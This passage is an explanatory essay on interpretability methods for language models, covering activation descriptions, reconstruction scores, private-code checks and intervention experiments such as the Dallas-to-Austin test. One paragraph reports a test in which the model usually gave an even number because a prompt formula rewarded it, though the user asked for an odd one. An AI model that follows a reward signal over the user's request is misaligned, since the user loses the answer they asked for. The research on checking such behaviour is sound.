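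Šekrst and Geld argue that the problem lies in the test itself, because a description can identify an activation without explaining it. They imagine a description that lists apologetic words that tend to accompany the activation, then gives its supposed purpose of breaking bad news gently. The list may be enough for the reconstructor to recover the activation. If we replaced the stated purpose with "the model is estimating the reader's social class", the score would change only to the extent that the new words changed the reconstructed vector, whether or not they were true.

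Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found some contrary evidence. Deleting true statements from descriptions worsened reconstruction more than deleting false ones did. However, the effect was noisy, and all these statements were about the text rather than the model's processing.

The verbaliser and reconstructor might also develop a private code, since they train together. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions and translated them into French, and the scores fell only slightly, which is good evidence against a code. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) adds a check with a second reconstructor that didn't train with the verbaliser. Neither check would catch the false explanation about social class, because a description can contain no code and still be wrong about what an activation does.

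Readers may not suspect such errors when the English is fluent. Anthropic introduced the tool to the public under the heading "Understanding what Claude thinks but doesn't say", while the technical paper advises reading descriptions for their themes and confirming anything important by other means. Šekrst and Geld worry that regulators and other non-specialists will treat the descriptions as testimony. Their evidence is news headlines rather than a study of readers, but research on written explanations of charts and decisions makes the worry reasonable.

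### What interventions can test

Researchers who look inside a network can reply that these explanations are testable, because they can change the network's internal state and see what happens. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph suggested that the model first arrived at "Texas" and then at "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento". If the graph had been wrong about that step, the answer would probably not have changed this way.

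This is an advantage over tests that only change a model's inputs, which can't isolate an intermediate step such as "Texas". The Dallas test also depends less on the replacement model than the graph does, because the answer "Sacramento" came from the original model, even though the features come from the replacement model.

Interventions generally support the graphs, but only roughly. Ameisen and colleagues compared the influence of one feature on another in the graph with the effect of removing the first feature from the original network, and found a correlation of 0.72. They also made matching changes in the copy and the original. One layer later, the effects were similar in direction (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the differences grew over further layers. In the case studies, they usually changed whole groups of features at once and reported the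 layers where the effect was largest, which makes it easier to confirm a graph. Some results were also less clear than the "Sacramento" one. When they suppressed the features for the final 6 in 36 + 59, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9. When they suppressed those for the final 9, it answered 91, although adding 6 and 6 would have given 92.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used interventions to test descriptions. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme for "grab it", the description referred to a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and changed related words to match, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activations. The model then switched to a rhyme about a mouse or a house about half the time.

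In another test, a user asked for an odd number, but the prompt also contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model usually gave an even number. Changing "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description, and adding the difference in the same way, made odd answers more common. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captured the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld reply that the activation might instead represent the instructions in the prompt or a tendency towards a certain answer, since the intervention would have the same effect either way. So the experiment shows that the activation influences the answer, but not that it represents a belief.

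An intervention therefore tests one prediction drawn from an explanation, not the whole explanation. The Dallas experiment supports the claim that the model went through Texas to answer that prompt, but it doesn't show that every other feature in the graph is labelled correctly or that the model takes the same route for other questions. Interventions also require time, expertise and access to the network's internals. The researchers who draw a graph have all three, but someone who sees only the finished diagram, or a paragraph about what Claude was "thinking", usually has to rely on the tests the researchers chose to run.
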